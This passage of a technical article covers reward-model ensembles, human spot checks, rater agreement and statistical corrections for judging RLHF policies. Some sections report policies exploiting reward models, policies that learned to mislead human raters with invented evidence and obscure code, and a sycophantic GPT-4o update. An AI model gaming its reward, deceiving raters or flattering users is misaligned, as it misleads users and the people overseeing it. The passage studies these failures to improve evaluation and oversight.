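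An outside reference standard can reveal errors that reward models share, but a noisy one makes the models' errors look more correlated than they are. If researchers measure errors by subtracting the scores of a single held-out judge, that judge's random errors become part of every model's measured error. Suppose the models' true error variance is 1 with a correlation of 0.3, and the judge's independent error variance is 0.5. The measured correlation is then (0.3 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.53. The measured disagreement between models doesn't change, because the judge's error cancels when one model's error is subtracted from another's. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges can correct the measured correlation if their errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors, but this independence is hard to arrange. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different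 families, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### How many opinions an ensemble is worth

The variance formula also gives an effective number of independent models, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Five models with an error correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These judges picked an answer instead of giving scores as reward models do. On 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 92.7 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5 percent. The best single judge reached 95.5 percent, but identifying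 it requires labels.

Kohli also gave the judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them, compared with 63.1 percent of the rest. The judges were more accurate when they agreed, but their 9.1 percent error rate on unanimous items was far above the roughly 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of those errors may be defensible answers, because people were divided on many items. But the judges' errors were still highly correlated on the items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.67 independent votes there.

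Using judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from an average of 0.44 for models from the same company to 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

Afrin and Shihab found something similar for reward models that give scores. Four reward models from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a single held-out reward model, and noise in that model's scores could make the errors look more correlated than they are, which would make the estimate of 1.5 too low.

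The error that remains after averaging the models' scores matters more when those scores are used to select a response. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for light-tailed errors, the response with the highest average score among n candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v log n), plus any constant offset for the prompt, where v is the error variance of the average score. For n = 32, the limit without the offset is 2.6σ with one model, 1.2σ with five independent models and 2.2σ with five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, where σ is the standard deviation of a single model's error.

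In a test on real data, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Compared with using one model, averaging all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. None of the other ways of combining scores (taking the minimum, applying an uncertainty penalty, or weighting by error correlations) picked clearly better answers than the plain mean. The model writing the answers rarely solved these problems, so the test could easily have missed small differences between the methods.

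### Why two early experiments disagreed

Two papers from 2023 reached different conclusions about how well ensembles prevent overoptimization. Coste and colleagues used the gold setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they randomly flipped 25 percent of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-n selection, up to n = 12,500, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance led to no overoptimization, but taking the mean did lead to it when labels were noisy. In a main test with small proxy reward models, combining five models improved the final gold score over the average result for one model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty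 to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which limited the policy's improvement. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained models five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4 percent on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 percent on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

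The reward models' choices differed much more than their accuracy. On both tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. As reinforcement learning changed a summarization policy, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more with one another, but partly because they shared errors. They overrated one another's chosen responses compared with models from other runs, so checking one against another gives false reassurance.

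Averaging the scores of several reward models improved best-of-n selection. With the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time using one model's scores, 87.3 percent using the average of five models from one pretraining run, and 90 percent using the average of five from different runs. These win rates may be too high because a larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries.

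Some errors remained even in the more varied ensembles. Policies trained against them wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied more from the source. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. On the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

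The source of the errors is a likelier explanation for Coste and colleagues' better results than more varied models, which can't explain them because all of the team's models came from one pretrained model. Five models can't learn a common pattern from randomly flipped labels, but they can from human preferences, which slightly favored longer summaries and more copying. Training exaggerated both. Lists are harder to explain this way, since they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A gold model also can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge that had not been trained on the preference data, it showed more overoptimization than their usual evaluator did. The two teams also used different models, tasks and lengths of training, so neither paper establishes the cause.

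An experiment with known correct answers supports the more pessimistic result. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school math using the average verdict of four language models from different developers, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average verdict kept improving, because the policy had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the judges accepted. In a separate run, where the policy was the only judge, showing it the correct answer on 1 percent of the training prompts greatly reduced the problem.

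### Reading an ensemble's scores

If reward models score a response on the same scale and disagree, at least one of them is wrong about it. A low average score on that response is weak evidence against the policy, so it makes sense to suspend judgment until a person has reviewed the response. If the models disagree more on average in a new setting than in a familiar one, the policy's overall score calls for the same caution, because part of any change in it may come from the reward models rather than the policy.

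Disagreement among reward models is only a rough guide to which scores are wrong. Gleave and Irving found that their ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its error. They suspected this was because all the models came from one pretrained model.

If the models agree on a low score, the policy may have behaved badly, or the models may share the same error. Agreement is stronger evidence that a score is right when the models differ in pretraining and data, though Kohli's results show that models from different developers can still share errors. It is weaker evidence when the policy was trained on the same ensemble. In the noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on the mean score, but only about 20 percent when training penalized disagreement. Low disagreement on the second policy's outputs is partly a result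 of that penalty, so it is poor evidence that the scores are right.

People therefore need to check some of the unanimous cases too. In Kohli's sentence test, a reviewer who read all 681 disputed items out of the 1,000 would have found about 251 of the majority's 280 errors. The other 29 were on items where the nine judges agreed.

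## Collecting human spot checks and judging their reliability

In a human spot check, people judge a sample of a policy's responses, and developers compare those judgments with the reward model's scores. A poor sample or unreliable raters make the comparison unreliable.

### Drawing the sample

The responses that raters check should come from the policy being judged, in the new setting, because a reward model can be accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on this policy's. Raters shouldn't see the reward model's score because it could sway them. In *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models carry a person's preferences from one task to another, two annotators saw the same answer and rubric as an automated judge but not the judge's verdict. The judge marked 12 of 30 cases as task failures, while the annotators marked 4 and 3.

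Developers should also decide beforehand what counts as an error and what they will do with the result. In *Whose Gold?*, a study of rater disagreement, Jha (2026) committed in advance to reporting a null result instead of adding models until a difference appeared.

The sample has to include responses that the reward model did not flag. Raters who read only flagged responses can find good responses that were flagged by mistake, but they never see bad responses that received high scores. In the second case of the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the policy writes twice as many bad responses as in the first, but the reward model's sensitivity has fallen from 80 to 40 percent, so the flagged responses include the same number of bad ones in both cases.

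| | Familiar inputs | Worse policy, less sensitive reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Good responses flagged | 19 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 68% | 69% |
| Bad responses not flagged | 10 | 60 |
| Bad responses expected in 100 random unflagged ones | 1 | 6 |

Someone who checked every flag would find almost no difference between the two cases.

### How many labels a check needs

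Suppose raters label n randomly chosen responses and find that the reward model is wrong on a share p of them. The 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an error rate of 20 percent, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 400 labels give about 4. Comparing two settings takes more labels. With 100 labels per setting, the margin on the difference between two rates near 20 percent is about 11 points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 490 per setting.

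The formula fails when raters find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, that chance is 5 percent when p is about 3 percent, so the true error rate could still be about 3 percent even if raters find no errors in 100 responses. The limit is roughly 3/n for larger samples too. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 by the same standard, a developer needs about 3,000 labeled responses with no errors.

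### Targeted samples and their weights

Errors often cluster, so developers can find more of them by choosing which responses to check. Stratified sampling divides the responses into groups, such as topics or score ranges, and draws a random sample from each. Targeted sampling favors suspicious responses, such as those to which the models in an ensemble give different scores. If some responses are more likely to be selected than others, the raw error count doesn't represent the policy's outputs. Developers correct for this by weighting each response by the inverse of its selection probability, so a response with a 1-in-5 chance of selection counts as five.

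In the earlier example's unfamiliar setting, the reward model flagged 135 of 1,000 responses, including 40 bad ones, and missed another 10 bad ones. Suppose raters read all 135 and a random fifth (173) of the other 865. On average, they find 40 bad responses in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw share of bad responses is 42 of 308, or 14 percent. Weighting each response in the second group by 5, because raters read only a fifth of that group, gives 40 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 50 bad responses, which is the correct 5 percent of the 1,000. Large weights make the estimate noisy, however. About 1 time in 10, the raters would find no bad responses among the 173 and estimate a total of 40. If raters read only the flagged responses, the unflagged ones have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct for that.

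Spot checks often target low-confidence cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker and ran it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. It was right on 87.7 percent of them overall, but on only 60.5 percent of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Those 280 contained about 111 of its 236 errors, so a reviewer who read only them would have missed more than half of the errors. The reviewer would also have measured an error rate of 39.5 percent, when the true rate was 12.3 percent.

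*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines low-confidence, random and active selection. People review every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The selection is active because each error they find moves the threshold, by an amount weighted by the inverse of the probability that the decision was selected for review. Suppose the random share is 5 percent, the target is for 10 percent of errors to escape review, and the step size is 0.01. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001, while an error found by a random check raises it by 0.17, so finding one high-confidence error leads to much more reviewing.

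Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review approaches the target even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores require more reviewing. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because with these settings it takes about 1,200 errors to ensure that the share is within 10 percentage points of the target.

Careful stratification may save few labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated the saving for a design that combines human labels with an AI judge's ratings. If those ratings explain 80 percent of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10 percent in another, taking more labels from the second group reduces the total needed by up to 12.9 percent. With 60 and 30 percent, the saving is only about 2 percent. A poor allocation can increase the total much more. In an example with two groups of 500, the best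 design needs 94 labels, but one that concentrates on the group where the judge is reliable needs 195 for the same precision.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested 21 combinations of ways to select human labels and correct AI labels on 2,361 social science hypotheses. Analyses using only 100 human labels reported a nonexistent effect about 10 percent of the time. Analyses that mixed human and AI labels without correction did so 30 to 40 percent of the time, probably because many biased labels make an estimate look precise without making it accurate.

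### How often raters agree

Raters often disagree about the same response. Researchers report raw agreement and also Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. κ and the percentage of agreement can differ sharply when errors are rare. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when AI models should use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the items, but κ was 0 because the result gives no evidence that they would agree on which items are bad.

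Agreement between human raters varies widely with the task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, with a κ of about 0.4, and agreement was higher on law than on the arts. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two raters judged 90 items and reached a κ of only 0.17. People aren't fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 percent of them.

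An AI judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with one another and still be unreliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a κ of 0.52 between a judge and a human on its hardest label, compared with 0.54 between two humans. But when both humans chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9 percent of the time.

Training the raters may help. In *ProcessPrefBench*, κ on preference ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.72 after the raters calibrated their judgments, though the second figure doesn't come from a test on fresh items.

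Rater errors make a reward model look less accurate than it is. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 71.4 percent when q is about 83 percent. A perfect reward model checked against one such rater would appear wrong on about 17 percent of comparisons.

Raters, like reward models, tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote removes far fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Five independent raters with that accuracy would be right about 90 percent of the time by majority vote, but the actual figure was 80.6 percent.

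Human judgments also depend on who the raters are. Jha studied a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed about half the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. These differences largely canceled out in the averages, and both groups ranked the six models identically. But Jha estimates that switching groups would change a ranking of ten models 86 percent of the time.

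### Errors in published human labels

Published datasets of human judgments also contain mistakes. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026), Song, Watson and colleagues audited the test split of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They measured how much seeing similar labeled pairs raised or lowered the probability a language model assigned to each recorded choice, and flagged the 450 most unusual of the 8,552 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged 31.5 percent of the flagged labels to be wrong, compared with 18.4 percent of randomly chosen ones.

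Only the random sample estimates the error rate of the whole split. If its estimate of 18.4 percent is right, about 1,570 labels are wrong, only about 142 of them in the flagged group. A perfect reward model would then score about 82 percent on this test, because it would disagree with the wrong labels.

But the arbiters were AI models, not people. When Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs as Gemini, all three models agreed on only 48 percent. Gemini identified 191 errors, but all three agreed on only 38. The estimated error rate therefore depends heavily on how strict the arbiter is, and even unanimous verdicts may reflect preferences the models share with each other but not with the original raters.

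### Raters misled by a trained policy

Raters can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models with about 7 billion parameters. Raters judged responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. In a reading task, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was correct, after reading the policy's argument for one of them. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

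| Setting | Rater error rate, before → after | Wrong responses approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the policies were trained, raters approved a larger share of their responses, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the responses were hardly more likely to be correct. The raters spent at least as long on the trained policies' responses, so they weren't making less effort. Those policies had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write programs that were harder to read. Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled in the same way.

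A later replication casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the reading texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the texts, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. They fixed both problems, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

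The original team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check long documents, and noted that shortening inputs is common in training software.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that matters most for spot checks, that real raters approved many more wrong answers from the trained policies. A developer therefore can't assume that raters' error rates on an earlier policy still hold for a new one. One precaution is to include some of the new policy's responses that have already been checked against an answer key or by an expert with plenty of time, and to measure the raters' error rate on those.

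AI assistance can help raters if it doesn't give them the answer. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, Jain and colleagues found that people were right 71.3 percent of the time without help. Showing them the fact-checker's search results and evidence improved their accuracy, but adding its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to trust it too much. The best combination used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and the judgments of people shown the evidence when it wasn't. It reached 91.3 percent accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3 percent when the people had no help. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. If an assistant shares the reward model's blind spot, the human labels could end up with it too.

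### CogEvol: a strict rater or a generous reward

*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. The reward for web pages combines AI judges' scores with the results of a program that operates each page's controls. To check the reward, the team had people rate 128 pages without access to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25.

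If the rater's scores are treated as correct, the reward model scored the pages 0.29 too high on average. *CogEvol* attributes this gap to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. The two sets of scores did rank the pages similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.749. But adding the same amount to every score leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so it can't show whether the rater scored too low or the reward model scored too high.

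The gap reversed on 18 pages that looked complete but did not respond to users. The reward was zero for all of them, but the rater gave 13 some credit, averaging 0.32 out of 5 across the 18. Part of the disagreement arises because the rater judged overall quality, while the reward's cut-off depended only on whether the page worked.

The effective sample size was also below 128, because the 128 pages came from eight prompts, with 16 pages each. If errors on pages from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5 times as large as for independent pages. The 128 pages then give about as much information as 23 independent ones. The report also refers to a single rater, whose strictness would affect every rating.

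### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which testers' impressions conflicted with quantitative checks. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small group of users and compare their reactions. Some expert testers, who talk with each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It went ahead with the release because the user data was positive, and later said this was the wrong decision.

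The A/B tests also relied on human judgments, but they measured whether users liked the model, and people often like being flattered. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so user approval was part of both the training target and the check. The testers' impressions came with no error rate or margin of error, but they were the only one of these checks that gave any sign of the problem.

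A question fixed in advance can measure only the faults that someone has thought of, so it helps to have some raters read responses without a set question, then count how often the faults they notice appear in a fresh random sample. OpenAI has committed to blocking releases based on such qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

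## Correcting reward-model scores with a small labeled sample

Raters can label perhaps a few hundred of a policy's responses, while a reward model can score hundreds of thousands. If the labeled responses are a random sample, developers can use them to estimate how far off the reward model's scores are on average and correct the policy's overall score by that amount. Statisticians have long studied how to combine many error-prone measurements with a few good ones, and the correction uses their methods. The corrected score is an estimate of what the policy would have scored if raters had labeled every response, so it still includes any errors the raters share.

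### Working backward from the error rates

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. The same calculation works for a reward model that flags bad responses. Let θ be the true share of bad responses and p the share that the reward model flags. Some flags fall on bad responses and others on good ones, so

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

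Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the reward model flags 13.5 percent of the responses to unfamiliar inputs. With the sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.98) measured on familiar data, the correction gives 0.115 / 0.78, the same mistaken 14.7 percent as before. With the values measured on the new data (0.80 and 0.90), it gives 0.035 / 0.70, the true 5 percent. The first estimate includes extra false alarms as bad behavior because the outdated specificity understates the false-alarm rate.

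Adding more labels from familiar data narrows the margin of error but leaves the estimate wrong. With 5,000 such labels, 250 of them on bad responses, the estimate would be 14.7 percent with a margin of error of about 1 point.

Statisticians call the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a reward model that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that flags good and bad responses equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies sampling noise in the numerator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to language models that judge answers as correct or incorrect, and gives a margin of error that includes uncertainty in both error rates. If raters label 200 random responses from the new setting, and the reward model scores so many others that their sampling error is negligible, that formula gives a margin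 of ±6.1 points on the corrected 5 percent. If the developers instead ignored the reward model and counted the bad responses among the 200, the margin would be ±3.0 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For all seven, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can help only if both are at least 85 percent. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to help.

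### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid the division. They estimate the average error itself and subtract it:

estimate = (average score on the unlabeled responses) − (average of score minus label on the labeled ones).

This correction solves the identity S = V + E for V, using the raters' sample to estimate E. In the example, a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. A typical sample of 200 contains 10 bad responses, and the reward model flags 8 of them along with 19 good ones, for a total of 27 flags. The average error is therefore (27 − 10)/200, or 8.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 13.5 percent gives 5 percent.

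The method, known as PPI, works with any reward model, however inaccurate. If the scores include the constant C(x) that training leaves undetermined, the constant appears in both averages and cancels, apart from sampling noise. But the labeled and unlabeled responses must come from the same distribution, and the reward model must not have been trained on the labels. If developers had trained it on the same 200 labels, its errors on them would be unusually small, so the correction would be too small.

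The labels don't have to be a simple random sample if they are given the inverse-probability weights used for targeted spot checks. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such weights to extend PPI to platforms where earlier votes determine which models people compare next. The better the AI judge predicts people's votes, the less random selection the method needs, but Sargent and colleagues prove that it still needs some when the judge is imperfect.

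In the example, PPI's margin of ±4.3 points is still wider than the ±3.0 from labels alone. The reward model misclassifies 10.5 percent of responses, while only 5 percent are bad, so a sample of 200 gives a less precise estimate of the average error than of the share of bad responses.

### Choosing how much weight the scores get

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the scores an adjustable weight, λ. In the example, the estimate becomes

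(share bad in the sample) + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample).

Setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from labels alone, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance, and developers can estimate that λ from the same data.

Suppose the 200 labeled responses include 12 bad ones and 31 flagged ones. The estimate from the labels alone is that 6 percent of responses are bad. But the reward model flagged 15.5 percent of the sample and only 13.5 percent of all responses, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad responses. Ordinary PPI subtracts the full 2-point difference, giving an estimate of 4 percent. This overcorrects because most flagged responses are good. About 30 percent of flagged responses are bad, compared with 1 percent of the others, so each extra flagged response in the sample means only about 0.28 extra bad ones on average.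 The best weight for the difference is therefore about 0.28, which gives a PPI++ estimate of 5.4 percent.

| Method, with 200 labels from the new setting | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.1 |
| PPI | ±4.3 |
| Labels alone | ±3.0 |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that for large samples the three corrections rank in this order when the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also compared the corrections on real Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using 10 percent of the votes as labels and two OpenAI models as judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on average, so they ruled out little. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

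Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no judgments, no other standard estimator has a lower large-sample variance than PPI++. For scores on a longer scale, a single weight may not be enough. For example, if quality rises steeply across the low scores and then levels off, fitting a curve that converts scores into expected labels gives narrower confidence intervals.

### Why a weak reward model saves few labels

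Even the best of these methods narrows the margin only from ±3.0 to ±2.7 points. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) explain why. With a very large scored sample, the share of human labels that an automatic score saves is about the square of its correlation with those labels. They derived this for comparisons between two translation systems, but the same formula holds for a single average.

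The correlation between flags and true labels in the example is 0.45, so using the reward model reduces the number of labels needed by 0.45², or 20 percent. The 200 labels give the same precision as 250 would without the reward model. Scoring more responses can't reduce the number further, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited number of scored responses. Halving the number of labels would require a correlation of 0.71, and reducing it by 90 percent would require 0.95.

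On familiar inputs, the same reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the true labels and save 52 percent of the labels. PPI++ would give a margin of ±2.1 points there. The reward model therefore saves fewer labels on unfamiliar inputs, where its scores most need correcting. Differences in C(x) between prompts reduce the saving further, because they add variation to the scores that is unrelated to quality.

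When the scores are worthless, the best λ is near zero and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels. A bad reward model therefore does little harm to the estimate, as long as the labels come from the setting developers want to measure.

### When old labels still work

Labeling a new sample for every setting is expensive, so developers may want to reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues work out when this is valid for each method. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains correct if the share of bad responses has changed but the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. PPI may not remain correct in that case, because the average error it corrects for depends on the mix of good and bad responses.

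Suppose developers have plenty of labels from the familiar setting in the example, where 5 percent of responses are bad and the reward model flags 5.9 percent. They use these labels to correct the scores in two new settings, one where the policy has become worse and the reward model's error rates are unchanged, and another where the policy is the same but the reward model wrongly flags more good responses.

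| What changed | Truly bad | Flagged | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 10% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 5% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is exact when only the policy has changed, but it is least accurate when the reward model's error rates have changed. If those rates are held fixed, only an increase in bad behavior can explain an increase in flags. Developers therefore can't use old error rates to tell whether the policy or the reward model caused the increase, because doing so assumes that the policy did.

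Lee and colleagues say their condition may fail if response length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two settings. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. This method deals only with differences that someone has thought of, and it needs enough labels in each group.

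### A shared calibration that reversed a comparison

When developers compare two models, reusing error rates halves the labeling. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning and chose an answer. Mistral Large, the judge, saw the reasoning but not the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true labels, and a random third of the questions served as the labeled sample.

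On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.25) and 0.38 for Qwen's (0.28 to 0.49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
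| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts favored the wrong model because the judge accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since an answer key also credits right answers reached by poor reasoning. When both models are assigned the same error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction divides the difference between their raw scores by J. Here that gives −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33 points, so the correction kept the wrong sign and made the difference 2.6 times as large.

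PPI++ got the direction of the lead right but overestimated its size, and its interval missed the true value. With twice as many labels, the interval was narrower but still missed. All these figures come from one random split of the questions. Because the judge is so weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labeled answers, so an unrepresentative labeled third would skew the estimate.

A shared calibration can mislead even when the error rates look similar. On math questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6). PPI++ with separate labels put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

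These results are consistent with the proof by Lee and colleagues. Its condition did not hold in biology, because the judge's error rates clearly depended on which model had written the answer. But developers can check that condition only by labeling answers from both models, which uses up much of the expected saving. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, all with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. If the error rates prove stable for a particular judge and set of models, later evaluations of those models can reuse them.

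### Testing the calibration on each new policy

Developers can also check directly whether an old calibration holds for a new policy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose the following procedure:

1. Label a sample of one policy's responses and fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected reference scores. The curve can also take response length into account.
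2. Have the new policy answer the prompts, score its answers with the judge and convert the scores with the same curve.
3. Label 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses and calculate each one's residual, which is the reference score minus the converted score.
4. Test whether the average residual is zero. If it isn't, recalibrate with labels from the new policy or don't report its score.

The average residual estimates −E for the converted scores, so this tests whether the average reward-model error is zero on the new policy's outputs.

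Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality answers. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, and the reference standard was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. GPT-5 scored every response, so the researchers knew each policy's true average by that standard.

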